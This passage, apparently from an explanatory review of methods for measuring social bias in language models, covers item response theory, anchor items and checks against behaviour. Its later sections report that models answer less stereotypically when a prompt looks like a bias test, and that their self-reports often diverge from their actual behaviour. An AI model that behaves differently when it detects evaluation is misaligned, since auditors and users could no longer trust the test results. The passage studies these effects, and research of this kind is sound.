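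A single trait can fit the answers well simply because they are too consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared pairs of scales from the same questionnaire. The answers were too similar to treat the scales as distinct in a third of comparisons for people and an average of two-thirds for the language models. The language-model answers came from personas rather than separate models, but the result suggests that a language model's answers can merge traits that are distinct in people. If its answers to both formats follow one broad idea of how a consistent or decent person would respond, a single trait may fit them well without being prejudice against a particular group.

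### Why a shared shift needs an anchor

We cannot tell from item response theory alone whether disguise makes biased answers easier to give or makes the models more prejudiced. In the original table, the disguised percentages fit traits of −1, 0 and 1 with a difficulty of 0. They fit traits of 1, 2 and 3 with a difficulty of 2 just as well, because only the difference between trait and difficulty affects the answers. In general, the predicted answers stay the same if we add c to every model's trait in the disguised format and subtract ac from every item's shift.

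*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation that applies DIF methods to prompts, notes that changing a prompt can alter both the difficulty of a task and what a model is able to do. It tested five open models under 6,005 combinations of prompt settings and found that their scores depended strongly on the prompt. Disguising a question might likewise change how biased a model is while it carries out the task, as well as how easily that bias shows. Campbell's argument assumes that the model's prejudice is the same in both formats.

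Psychologists deal with this using anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups. If an anchor has no shift, any change in the answers to it must come from the trait, and researchers can measure the other items' shifts against it. A wrong anchor distorts the estimates of the trait and the other items' shifts. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose true shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If researchers choose the fifth item as the anchor, they set its shift to zero. The three unaffected items then appear to have shifts of −0.8, the fourth appears to have a shift of −0.2, and the average trait seems to rise by 0.8. This description fits the data exactly as well as the correct one.

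Anchors are especially hard to find for disguised tests because disguise changes every item. A study could ask some identical questions in both settings, for instance after a dialogue and after the same facts in ordinary sentences. If those answers also change, the setting has probably affected the model's general tendency and not only its responses to the disguised items. This works only if the extra questions measure the same bias without revealing the disguised test's purpose.

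Another approach is to assume that most items behave alike. If disguise shifts five equally discriminating items by 2, 2, 2, 2.6 and 2.8, a common rule is to treat the median, 2, as a change in prejudice, which leaves item-specific shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. But using the median is a choice, because the data fit equally well if prejudice stays the same and disguise makes every item at least 2 units easier.

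The differences between items are the same under either description. The fifth item, for example, shifts by 0.8 more than the first, though the data do not show which of the two is unusual. Researchers can therefore test whether disguise affects some stereotypes more than others without finding an anchor. They need an anchor only to determine how much of the shared shift comes from the trait and how much from the items.

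### The same benchmark in different languages

No published study appears to have run a full invariance test on direct and disguised bias items. Ye and colleagues say the systematic use of item response theory to analyse bias, including tests for differential item functioning, is still at an early stage. Oldenhof and colleagues' work on Straattaal covers a similar subject, but it compares scores for whole models, and its seven models are far too few to test individual items.

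The nearest parallel is a study of translated questions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models two benchmarks, one with 250 maths problems in 11 languages and the other with 400 multiple-choice questions on general subjects in seven. Each language version corresponds to a question format, and the same models answered every version.

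Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages as anchors. They then measured how much harder or easier each remaining item became relative to English, after allowing for the models' generally weaker performance in some languages. On average, 48% of the maths problems they tested and 32% of the general questions shifted significantly. The figure varied by language, reaching 69% for general questions in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the probability of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty.

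Yet the models' ranking was stable in maths. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the maths problems using data from one language and ranked the models by their accuracy on those problems. For models left out of the selection, this ranking typically correlated at about 0.95 with the ranking on the full benchmark in another language. So nearly half the items can change while the totals still agree closely, much as in the invented example at the start of this section. Wide differences in the models' mathematical ability help keep the ranking stable, but models may differ much less in prejudice.

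Difficulty was far more stable across languages than discrimination. On the maths problems, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means that items have the same order in every language. Noise alone does not explain the low figure, because Dhar and colleagues checked that estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language. But discrimination was so unstable that they could not find suitable anchors for it, so they tested only for shifts in difficulty. Equal discrimination across formats, which corresponds to equal loadings in the factor model, may therefore be the hardest requirement to test and the most likely to fail.

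Some of the significant shifts may be false positives. Dhar and colleagues chose the anchors from the same data they used for the tests, and Wallin and Huang warn that ordinary significance tests can be unreliable when anchors are chosen this way. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and any that shared a base model would have added less evidence than independent models. Translating a question also does not disguise it, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how many bias items would shift between direct and disguised formats.

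### Too few models, and too few biased answers

A study of 20 models could estimate the average effect of disguise reasonably well, but not the effect on individual items. Suppose the models' traits vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the items have a discrimination of 1, and each model answers each item once in each format. If an item's difficulty is 2 in one format and 0 in the other, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.8, even if the researchers know every model's trait. An estimated shift of 2 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.6. The margin of error for the difference between two items' shifts would be about plus or minus 2.3, so the study could detect only very large differences. With 100 independent models, that margin falls to about 1.

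Repeated answers and rewordings reduce this noise only partly, because a model may respond unusually to one statement however it is worded. The problem is larger with related models. If ten versions of one base model all respond unusually to a statement, an analysis that treats them as independent will find DIF even though only one model family is unusual.

The forum post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies these methods to responses from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks were not designed as matched direct and disguised pairs, so their items would differ in content as well as format.

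Another problem is that nearly all models reject the direct statements. If all 20 models reject a statement, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from practically zero to about 14%. For a discrimination of 1, the difficulty could then be anything above about 1.8 for an average model, so the format shift has no upper limit either. The responses also contain no information about discrimination, because every model gave the same answer. The software may still print an estimate, but it will come mostly from assumptions built into the analysis.

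Milder statements can help, as long as the disguised versions become milder too. Rating scales can also help, because they distinguish "disagree" from "strongly disagree" even when no model agrees outright. Versions of IRT for ordered answers allow disguise to shift each step of the scale by a different amount. These versions need even more data and bring back the problem of what the middle answer means. Leaving out refusals can distort their estimates, as it can distort simple scores.

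With limited data, researchers can estimate how much the format shift varies across items instead of testing each item separately. They can treat the shifts as a sample from a normal distribution and estimate its standard deviation, which pools information from all the items. If the standard deviation is 0.2, most items' shifts lie within 0.4 of the average. An item that would get 50% biased answers with an average shift would then typically get between about 40% and 60%. A standard deviation of 1 would mean that disguise affects different stereotypes very differently. The standard deviation doesn't depend on how the shared shift is divided between the trait and the items, provided the items discriminate about equally. However, researchers can't make confident claims about any one item with this method, and they have to show that the result doesn't depend heavily on the assumed distribution.

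### When different models are biased on different items

Under both the one-parameter and the two-parameter model, a language model with more of the trait is more likely to give a biased answer to every item. Neither can therefore represent a case where one language model is biased mainly about gender and another mainly about religion. Adding a trait for each topic would help, but researchers don't always know in advance which items belong together.

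Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, use a version of IRT that finds such patterns in the answers. It places models and items on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

log-odds = θ + β − distance

Here θ is the model's overall performance and β is how easy the item is. A model does better on items close to it than its overall performance suggests, and worse on items far away. Luo and colleagues applied this to 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from a reasoning benchmark.

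Nearby questions on the map often had the same correct answer, such as "yes" or "no". In one set of 250 questions, a model got all 122 questions with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong, while another did the opposite. A habit of giving one answer can explain this pattern, but a single ability can't.

The scoring method alone affected how questions clustered. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues gave 17 models identical multiple-choice questions and scored the probability each model assigned to either an option's label, such as "(B)", or its full text. Questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly with label scoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete clustering, the difference was 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.09. Adding one small model raised the estimate to 0.09, so a result from so few models can depend heavily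 on which ones are included.

Researchers could use the same method to place the direct and disguised versions of every bias item on one map. The pattern of bias depends mainly on content if the two versions of a stereotype lie close together, and mainly on format if all the direct items lie on one side and all the disguised ones on the other. Most bias studies have too few models to place items precisely, though, so the map would be more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them.

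The method can also estimate how much a model's answering habits contribute to its score. Luo and colleagues compared a version of Phi-3 with a version of DeepSeek-R1 whose totals on the reasoning benchmark differed by only 14 correct answers. When they removed the estimated effect of the correct answer's category, Phi-3 fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 344th to 97th.

Using such a correction to remove the effect of disguise may not recover the ranking that direct questions would give. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with labels and text, the uncorrected ranking from label scoring correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from scoring the text of options shown without labels. After they added terms for the labels and left those terms' contribution out of the scores, the correlation fell to 0.88.

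## Checking scores against what models do

Direct and disguised scores could agree item by item and still fail to predict how a model treats people in ordinary use. Both kinds of item are short, artificial questions, and a model's answers to them may not match what it does when it writes a long story or shortlists job applicants. A behavioural check compares the scores with how the model handles a task that someone might really give it. The check is also useful when the two formats disagree. If disguised scores predict which models favour men in hiring and direct scores don't, an employer has a reason to use the disguised test, even if nobody yet knows why the two differ.

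The distinction between a disguised item and a behaviour isn't sharp. Bai and colleagues' decision task, for example, resembles a real request but makes the model choose between two people it is told almost nothing about.

### Choosing a behaviour that matches

The behaviour used to check a score should be about as broad as the questions behind the score. "Women are bad at managing people" is a single narrow claim, so one kind of decision about managers is a fair check. A 22-item questionnaire on sexism covers too much for any single task to represent. The behaviour should also involve the same group, trait and situation as the questions. LaPiere's letter was about Chinese guests in general, but the innkeepers had served one particular, polite couple.

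| Score | Weak check | Closer check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that women are bad at managing people | Warm words in women's reference letters | Ratings of identical applications for a management job under a man's or a woman's name |
| Association of old age with confusion about phones | Hiring decisions about older people | Instructions for the same app, written for a user aged 25 or 75 |
| A broad sexism questionnaire | Any one task | An average over hiring, letters, advice and stories |

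Kurdi and colleagues found that a close match between the test and the behaviour was one feature of IAT studies with higher correlations between the two. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites a correlation of about 0.47 with human behaviour for questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which concern a specific act rather than a general trait. The paper compares these with broad personality questionnaires in language models, because the breadth of the questionnaires used in earlier work could explain some of the gaps between self-reports and behaviour.

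Matching test scenarios to a questionnaire does not always make its scores predict behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) bases its scenarios directly on the questionnaire's statements. Yet for several traits, the statements a model rated more highly tended to go with weaker behaviour in the scenarios.

### Questionnaires against letters, housing and advice

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jana Jung and three colleagues compared models' scores on prejudice questionnaires with how the models behaved. They gave 17 models the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, an eight-item scale of racism towards Black Americans, and a 30-item questionnaire about five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They sent each item as a separate request and had each model complete all three questionnaires five times.

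To test reliability, the researchers reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, and ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. Averaging their results over the 17 models gives these shares of unchanged answers:

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Reversed answer options | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Different punctuation | 92% | 89% | 88% |

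People also change some answers when an item is reworded, so Jung and colleagues compared the models with 144 Americans who answered both versions. Most models were about as consistent as people. Changing answers when the options are reversed is a more serious problem, because reversal leaves the meaning intact. On the sexism questionnaire, the share of unchanged answers ranged from 91% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 19% for a smaller one. On the racism scale, the smallest Gemma model changed none of its answers when the punctuation changed and all of them when the options were reversed, which is what would happen if it always picked the option in the same position, such as the first.

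These figures count any change in an answer, even from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", so they do not measure how stable the models' ranking is. That ranking matters most when researchers correlate the scores with behaviour.

Each questionnaire had a matching task:

- For sexism, the models wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman named Kelly and half for a man named Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. The score measures how much more often stereotypically female words appear in Kelly's letters and stereotypically male words in Joseph's.
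- For racism, a user described as Black or white asked where to live in one of ten American cities, and the model recommended five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. The score is the difference between the two users in a neighbourhood index based on seven measures, such as income and unemployment.
- For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas. GPT-4o then judged whether the advice favoured the value in question, and its verdicts matched human ones in 88% of a sample of 100.

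One model, Centaur, didn't follow the task instructions well enough, which left 16 for the comparison. If the questionnaires predict behaviour, models that score higher on them should also score higher on the tasks. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, ranging from weak to strong, and negative or weakly positive for the moral values. Jung and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire scores do not reflect what the models do and can be misleading. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score on the questionnaire but the highest on the letters.

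### Two biases in one format

Scores on the sexism and racism questionnaires, by contrast, correlated at 0.47. A model's sexism score therefore predicts its answers about race on a similar questionnaire better than it predicts the wording of its letters about women, which is a clear failure in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Jung and colleagues treat the 0.47 correlation between sexism and racism scores as evidence for the questionnaires, because sexism and racism also go together in people. The shared format could explain the correlation just as well, but a tendency to agree with statements is probably not the main reason. The sexism questionnaire has 16 forward-keyed items and six reverse-keyed ones, so a tendency to agree that adds one point to every answer raises the average score by 10/22, or 0.45 points. It raises the average racism score by only about 0.13 points, because that scale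 has three agreement items keyed forward and two keyed in reverse. It should also make fairness and hostile sexism scores rise together, but these correlated at −0.37. A more likely shared cause is training that teaches some models to reject every openly prejudiced statement.

Across the 16 models, the published scores on the letter and housing tasks have a rank correlation of only 0.10. The two tasks therefore show no sign of a general level of biased behaviour that the questionnaires failed to detect. The tasks also have very different formats, whereas the questionnaires share one.

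### Do the letters measure the same sexism?

The negative correlations are evidence against the questionnaires only if the tasks measure sexism and racism well. The letter score has several weaknesses. It uses five categories of words, three stereotypically male (such as ability) and two stereotypically female (such as communal words like "warm" and "caring"). For each category, the researchers calculated the odds that a word in the letters belonged to it, then divided the odds for one gender by the odds for the other. The score is the average of the five ratios, and 1 means no difference.

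The communal list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". English uses "her" in both "I recommend her" and "her work", but the equivalents for a man are "him" and "his". A letter about a woman will therefore contain more words from the list than an otherwise identical letter about a man.

Suppose two letters of 1,000 words are identical apart from the pronouns. Each has 22 possessive pronouns, eight object pronouns and ten other communal words. The woman's letter has 40 matches, but the man's has 18 because his possessive pronouns don't count. That gives a ratio of (40/960)/(18/982), or about 2.3. If the ratio is 1 in the other four categories, the average is 1.25. The actual scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, so grammar may account for a good part of their distance from 1. Differences between models may also depend partly on how often each one repeats the person's name instead of using a pronoun.

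The task uses only two names, Kelly and Joseph, so the score cannot separate gender from whatever else those names suggest. The scores were fairly stable over the five runs, with a reliability of about 0.8 for the averages, but every run used the same names and word lists, so repeating the task doesn't remove this problem.

Even a perfect count of gendered words would measure something different from the questionnaire. Half of the questionnaire measures hostile sexism, with items such as "Women are too easily offended", and the other half measures a protective, flattering kind. Calling a woman warm in a letter is a stereotype, but a writer can do it without believing that women seek power over men. The human study that Jung and colleagues cite linked sexism to harsher evaluations of female applicants and fewer recommendations for management jobs, so having the models evaluate applicants would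 be a closer check.

The housing results are harder to dismiss because 15 of the 16 models clearly recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users, and the average gap is equivalent to about 0.3 standard deviations on each of the seven measures. But the score depends on what a model has learned about the neighbourhoods as well as on bias, because without that information it cannot sort them by race or income. Among the 14 open models in the comparison, the housing score has a rank correlation of 0.79 with the number of parameters. The four Qwen 2.5 models, from smallest to largest, scored 0.86, 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21.

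Jung and colleagues also note that larger models within a family tended to have lower racism scores on the questionnaire. Model size alone could therefore produce the negative correlation, if larger models have learned both to reject racist statements and to tell neighbourhoods apart. In that case, the questionnaire would still be a poor guide to which model steers Black users towards poorer areas, but the result would not show that models with less racist attitudes behave worse.

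### What 16 models can show

With 16 independent models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.50 to differ significantly from zero. If the true correlation were 0.36, the average between self-reports and behaviour in people, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and would find a negative correlation about one time in twelve. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.33 for an observed correlation of −0.2, and from about −0.80 to 0 for one of −0.5. A strong negative correlation is therefore good evidence against a useful positive one, but a weak negative correlation is little evidence either way.

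The 16 models also come from only four developers (Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba), so their results are less independent than the interval calculations require. The same applies to the correlation of 0.47 between the questionnaires, whose interval would run from about zero to 0.78 even if the 17 models were independent. The study gives good reason not to treat a low questionnaire score as proof of fair behaviour, but it does not establish that the relationship is truly negative.

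### Bedtime stories, personas and language exercises

Indirect tests, like direct questionnaires, can fail to predict behaviour. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested one bias, the link between gender and occupation, with different tasks. Their standard test gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female next words. The realistic tasks ask for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an accountant for product designers, or a short paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers call these realistic tasks RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

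They used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female ones, and three scores:

- neutrality, the average size of the gap between male and female results, in either direction
- skew, the average lead of male over female results
- stereotype, the average lead of results that match the occupation's majority gender.

A model that made every character male would score 1 for neutrality and skew but 0 for stereotype. A model that always followed the majority gender would score 1 for neutrality and stereotype but 0 for skew.

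Three scores on each of three realistic tasks give nine rank correlations with the standard test. They ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12, and none was significant. The test and the tasks match in content much better than the sexism questionnaires and letters did, so a difference in subject is a less likely explanation for the weak correlations. However, all nine correlations come from the same seven models, the only ones with both kinds of score, and with so few models even a correlation of 0.57 is well short of significance. The models were versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, which are now old.

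Results on the realistic tasks barely correlated with each other either. Their rank correlations, averaged over the three scores, were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. If all the tasks reflected one general gender bias equally well and correlated at 0.09, roughly the average of those figures, even a perfect measure of that bias would correlate with each task at only √0.09, or 0.3. The average of ten such tasks would have a reliability of (10 × 0.09)/(1 + 9 × 0.09), or about 0.5, and the perfect measure would correlate with it at √0.5, or about 0.7. A weak correlation with a single behaviour is therefore poor evidence against a broad test. A company that wants to use a model for a particular task, such as writing bedtime stories, should still test it on that task.

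Testing more models does not necessarily show that indirect tests predict behavior. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between associations inside the models and bias in applications. Those models were much simpler than today's.

Behaviour may be more consistent on other subjects. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared profiles of behaviour across registers and found an average correlation of 0.76, while questionnaire scores differed from behaviour by 22.7 percentage points on average. But a correlation between profiles can be high because most models share the same strengths and weaknesses, so it doesn't show that the models would rank in the same order.

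### A questionnaire written for language models

The gap between questionnaires and behaviour might exist only because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people. Contreras's questionnaire can test this, because its items are about the habits of language models. The 25 models' answers to it fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each model also responded to 20 ordinary requests five times, and 151 people rated a sample of these responses on the same five habits.

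The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings does not explain this well, because guardedness had the most reliable ratings (0.62) and its correlation with self-reports was still −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

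Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation was 0.40, or 0.71 after correction for noise, though the interval for the uncorrected figure included zero. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Prejudice is harder to observe than verbosity and carries more moral weight, so there is little reason to expect questionnaires about it to do better.

Self-reported responsiveness also correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three language models but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. Language models may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like, and that idea could also shape their self-reports. A behavioural check that uses a model as judge therefore needs human ratings for comparison. This includes the advice task, although GPT-4o decided only whether advice favoured a stated action, which leaves less room for this effect than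 a general rating does.

### Behavioural tests have formats too

How much bias appears in a model's behaviour can depend on the task, as it can in a benchmark. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, had models take a general knowledge test as different kinds of people and found negligible differences in the scores. Bias was more visible when the models graded a user's answers, and pronounced when they advised users on what salary to ask for. Unlike the test questions, which have the same correct answers for everyone, salary advice requires a guess about what a particular person can expect to earn.

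Audits of decisions give a model similar applications under different names. Some found that models favour women and minorities, and others found the reverse. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) suggests that the test format could explain the disagreement. It gave 14 models requests for financial help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had a small advantage. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions lower than White ones, and Black and White claimants did not clearly differ.

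Disguise had a larger effect when the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. The typical model always split the money equally when the requests differed only in names that signalled race. It did so only 2% of the time when the requests also described different situations, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. These averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so both bias and random variation raise them. Part of the increase may therefore come from random variation, which is absent when a model always splits the money equally.

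Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the conflict between rating and ranking extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no reversal. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

In hiring, ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.047 points, about half the gap in Lukk's study and not significant after the correction. Rankings differed by 0.008 positions, with an interval from −0.044 to 0.060, so a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants is unlikely in hiring. The rankings for lending and triage were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size. The models could also give tied ranks, so a reversal might still appear in an audit that doesn't allow ties.

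The study offers another explanation for equal treatment in obvious audits, which is that the applications don't differ in any relevant way. Lukk thought the equal treatment was specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when requests differed in the cause of the hardship. But the cause is a reason to treat people differently. Vohra and Ravikiran included applications that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, and the models tied all of these, as they did all those that differed only in race. Equal ranks for otherwise identical applications are therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding a racial preference. The hobby results don't rule out a hidden preference, because the models also described most of the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness or bias when asked what the request was for.

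Being listed first also improved ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between groups in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The data can't establish which effect is larger, but an auditor who always listed one group first could easily mistake the effect of position for bias.

A similar mistake occurred within the study. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points. The schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, while applications with White names averaged 3.39. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to −0.01.

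## Finding out why the formats disagree

A behavioural check can show an employer which test to use for hiring, but not why direct and disguised scores differ. Even with well-matched items and no yes-saying, at least four things could produce a gap. A model may recognise the subject of a direct question and give the answer its developers trained it to give. It may respond to signs that the prompt is a test. It may treat the disguised task as a question about which stereotypes exist. Or the disguised task may leave no room for the intermediate steps in which the model would detect and avoid a stereotype. Researchers can test each explanation by changing one feature of the prompt at a time.

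None of the four makes the disguised answer a truer reflection of the model than the direct one. A trained tendency to reject stereotypes is as much a part of the model as the associations it learned earlier, and both affect the responses users get.

### Recognising the topic

A model trained to avoid offence has probably seen many statements like "Women are bad at managing people", which names a group and insults it. A list containing "Julia" and "office" is less obviously about gender bias. If models show less bias in direct answers because they recognise the topic, then making the topic harder to spot should raise the bias in those answers, and making it easier to spot should lower the bias in disguised ones.

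Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, studied recognition in questionnaires about values and personality. They gave eight open-weight models four standard questionnaires, then measured how the models responded to realistic requests, such as one about inviting a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Each request came with ready-made replies, which earlier researchers had linked to values and traits by asking 681 people how close each reply was to their own thinking. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability it gave to the linked replies, which measures how likely it was to write them.

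Two questionnaires about values put each model's values in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, and two about personality correlated at 0.77. The questionnaires' average correlations with the replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. Models also gave similar ratings to questionnaire items about the same thing. The value or trait an item measured accounted for 53% of the variation in answers to the longer values questionnaire and 49% for the longer personality one, compared with 23% and 9% expected by chance. It accounted for no more of the variation in the replies than expected by chance.

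Song and colleagues trace this consistency to the questionnaires' wording. The item "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" almost names the trait of agreeableness. They asked models whether an item measured a given value or trait, and scored how well the models recognized it, with 1 being perfect. The average score was between 0.68 and 0.84 on the four questionnaires and about 0.10 on the realistic requests and replies.

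This does not show that recognition causes the consistency. If recognition were the cause, the models that recognise items best should also answer most consistently. For the seven models with both figures, the rank correlation between recognition and consistency works out at −0.75 on the longer personality questionnaire and about zero on the longer values questionnaire. GPT-OSS 120B recognised nearly every personality item but gave the least consistent answers, while Gemma 3 4B recognised the fewest and was the most consistent.

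The reply scores may also be too noisy to reveal traits that exist. The probability of a reply depends on its length and style as well as the values it expresses. The scoring, as the paper describes it, also treats strong positive and negative links between a reply and a value the same way, which would mix replies that express the value with replies that reject it. A more direct test would be to reword the questionnaire items so that the trait is harder to recognise, while keeping the rating scale.

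### Choosing between equally acceptable answers

Another way to test for approved answers is to ask for them. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answer a personality questionnaire as 50 invented people with known profiles. One instruction asked for honest answers, and the other for answers that would make a really good impression. The researchers used item response theory to estimate the traits and calculated the shift between the instructions as

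shift = mean(θ_good − θ_honest)/SD(θ_good − θ_honest)

where θ is a persona's estimated level of a trait under each instruction. The sign is reversed for neuroticism, so a positive shift is always towards the more desirable answer. Dividing by the standard deviation means that a modest change can give a large shift if all the personas change by similar amounts.

On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. Okada and colleagues then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". The models had to judge which statement described the persona better, and by how much. The shifts became much smaller in most models, often close to zero, but some models still shifted noticeably.

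The scoring equation helps to explain why this works. The log-odds of leaning towards the right-hand statement depend on

(a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L)/√2

where a is how strongly each statement reflects its trait and θ is the level of that trait. If the instruction to impress adds the same amount to the appeal of both statements, it cancels. The pairs did give less accurate estimates of the personas' true profiles than the ratings did, though most correlations with those profiles stayed above 0.5. Part of the loss may come from having only 30 answers instead of 60.

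The experiment shows that models can give a more flattering account when told to, but not that they do so unprompted. A model that already gives the most approved answers under the honest instruction would show no shift. This is a problem for measuring stereotypes, where direct scores are often near zero from the start. The personas avoided it because an unpleasant persona's answers can become much more flattering, but those answers reveal little about the model's own bias.

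To adapt the method to prejudice, researchers could pair two similarly offensive claims, such as that women are bad at managing people and that men are bad at looking after children. A stereotype and its denial wouldn't form a matched pair because they aren't equally acceptable. The model's choices would show which stereotype it leans towards, but not whether it accepts either. If those choices matched its scores on disguised questions better than its ratings of the same claims did, that would be good evidence that socially approved answers in the ratings were hiding differences between stereotypes.

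### When the disguise changes the meaning

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested recognition using questions about prejudice itself. The disguised question asked Llama 3 70B to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The direct question asked how far it agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. The researchers matched the two questions closely in length, word order and content. They compared the base model with the version Meta had trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

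The trained model agreed with far fewer of the stereotyped links than the base model (8.1% compared with 49.6%), but more of its pairings were stereotyped (91.4% compared with 64.1%). When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the trained model's share of stereotyped pairings fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing. When the prompt said that the words were colours, the share was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. The trained model therefore seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colours.

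Tests inside the smaller Llama 3 8B support this. Sun and colleagues copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. The trained model then favoured colour, while the base model slightly favoured race. When they inserted the activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the pairing task, the trained model's stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

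Sun and colleagues suggest that training against racist answers takes effect only when the model represents the topic as race. The results fit this recognition explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which "black" as a colour has more negative associations than "Black" as a group of people. Changing the meaning of the word would then lower the score even if training had created no special response to race. On either account, 91.4% is poor evidence of a hidden opinion about Black people. The same ambiguity may explain why GPT-4 scored so high with the words "black" and "white" in Bai and colleagues' tests, whereas names typical of Black people produced no stereotyped associations on average across their eight models.

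A cleaner test would make the topic more obvious without changing what any word means. For example, researchers could add "Julia is a woman and Ben is a man" to the word task about careers. If the recognition explanation is right, the added sentence should reduce stereotyped pairings, and reduce them more in trained models than in base models.

### Signs of a test

A prompt can look like a test whatever its topic. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), Gao and Kreiss varied two features of prompts that describe a person with a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache. Some prompts mentioned gender and others did not. Some gave an instruction, such as "Complete the following description", and others left the model to continue the text. For six open-weight models, the researchers measured how likely "he", "she" and "they" were in each version. They calculated the change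 between two versions as

change = ½ × Σ|P₁ − P₂|

where P₁ and P₂ are a pronoun's shares in the two versions, and the sum runs over the three pronouns. If "he" falls from 60% to 20%, "they" rises from 10% to 50% and "she" stays at 30%, the change is 0.4.

The average change was about 0.5 in most models. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1 8B. Across models, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely in the versions that looked more like a bias test.

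This pattern could mean that models behave better on tests, but the versions also differ in other ways. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different request from asking for a word. In the printed multiple-choice prompts, the version that mentions gender offers "they" where the other offers "she", which could by itself increase the use of "they". Instructions are also common in ordinary use. And a model that says "they" more often may still be just as stereotyped when it chooses "he" or "she", just as a model that refuses more often may be no less biased when it answers.

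Gao and Kreiss also made a simpler change, putting "Gender Bias Test:" before each question in an existing benchmark that asks whether activities suit men or women. The bias score of Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, fell from 0.80 to 0.19 on one set of questions and from 0.78 to 0.17 on another. Scores also fell for the three smaller versions of the model. But on the first set, Flan-T5-XXL's answers also became more uniform. Their entropy, which is 1 for an even split between two answers and 0 if the answer is always the same, fell from 0.96 to 0.35. A model that gives one answer to everything gets a bias score of zero, so part of the improvement may come from the model giving the same answer more often.

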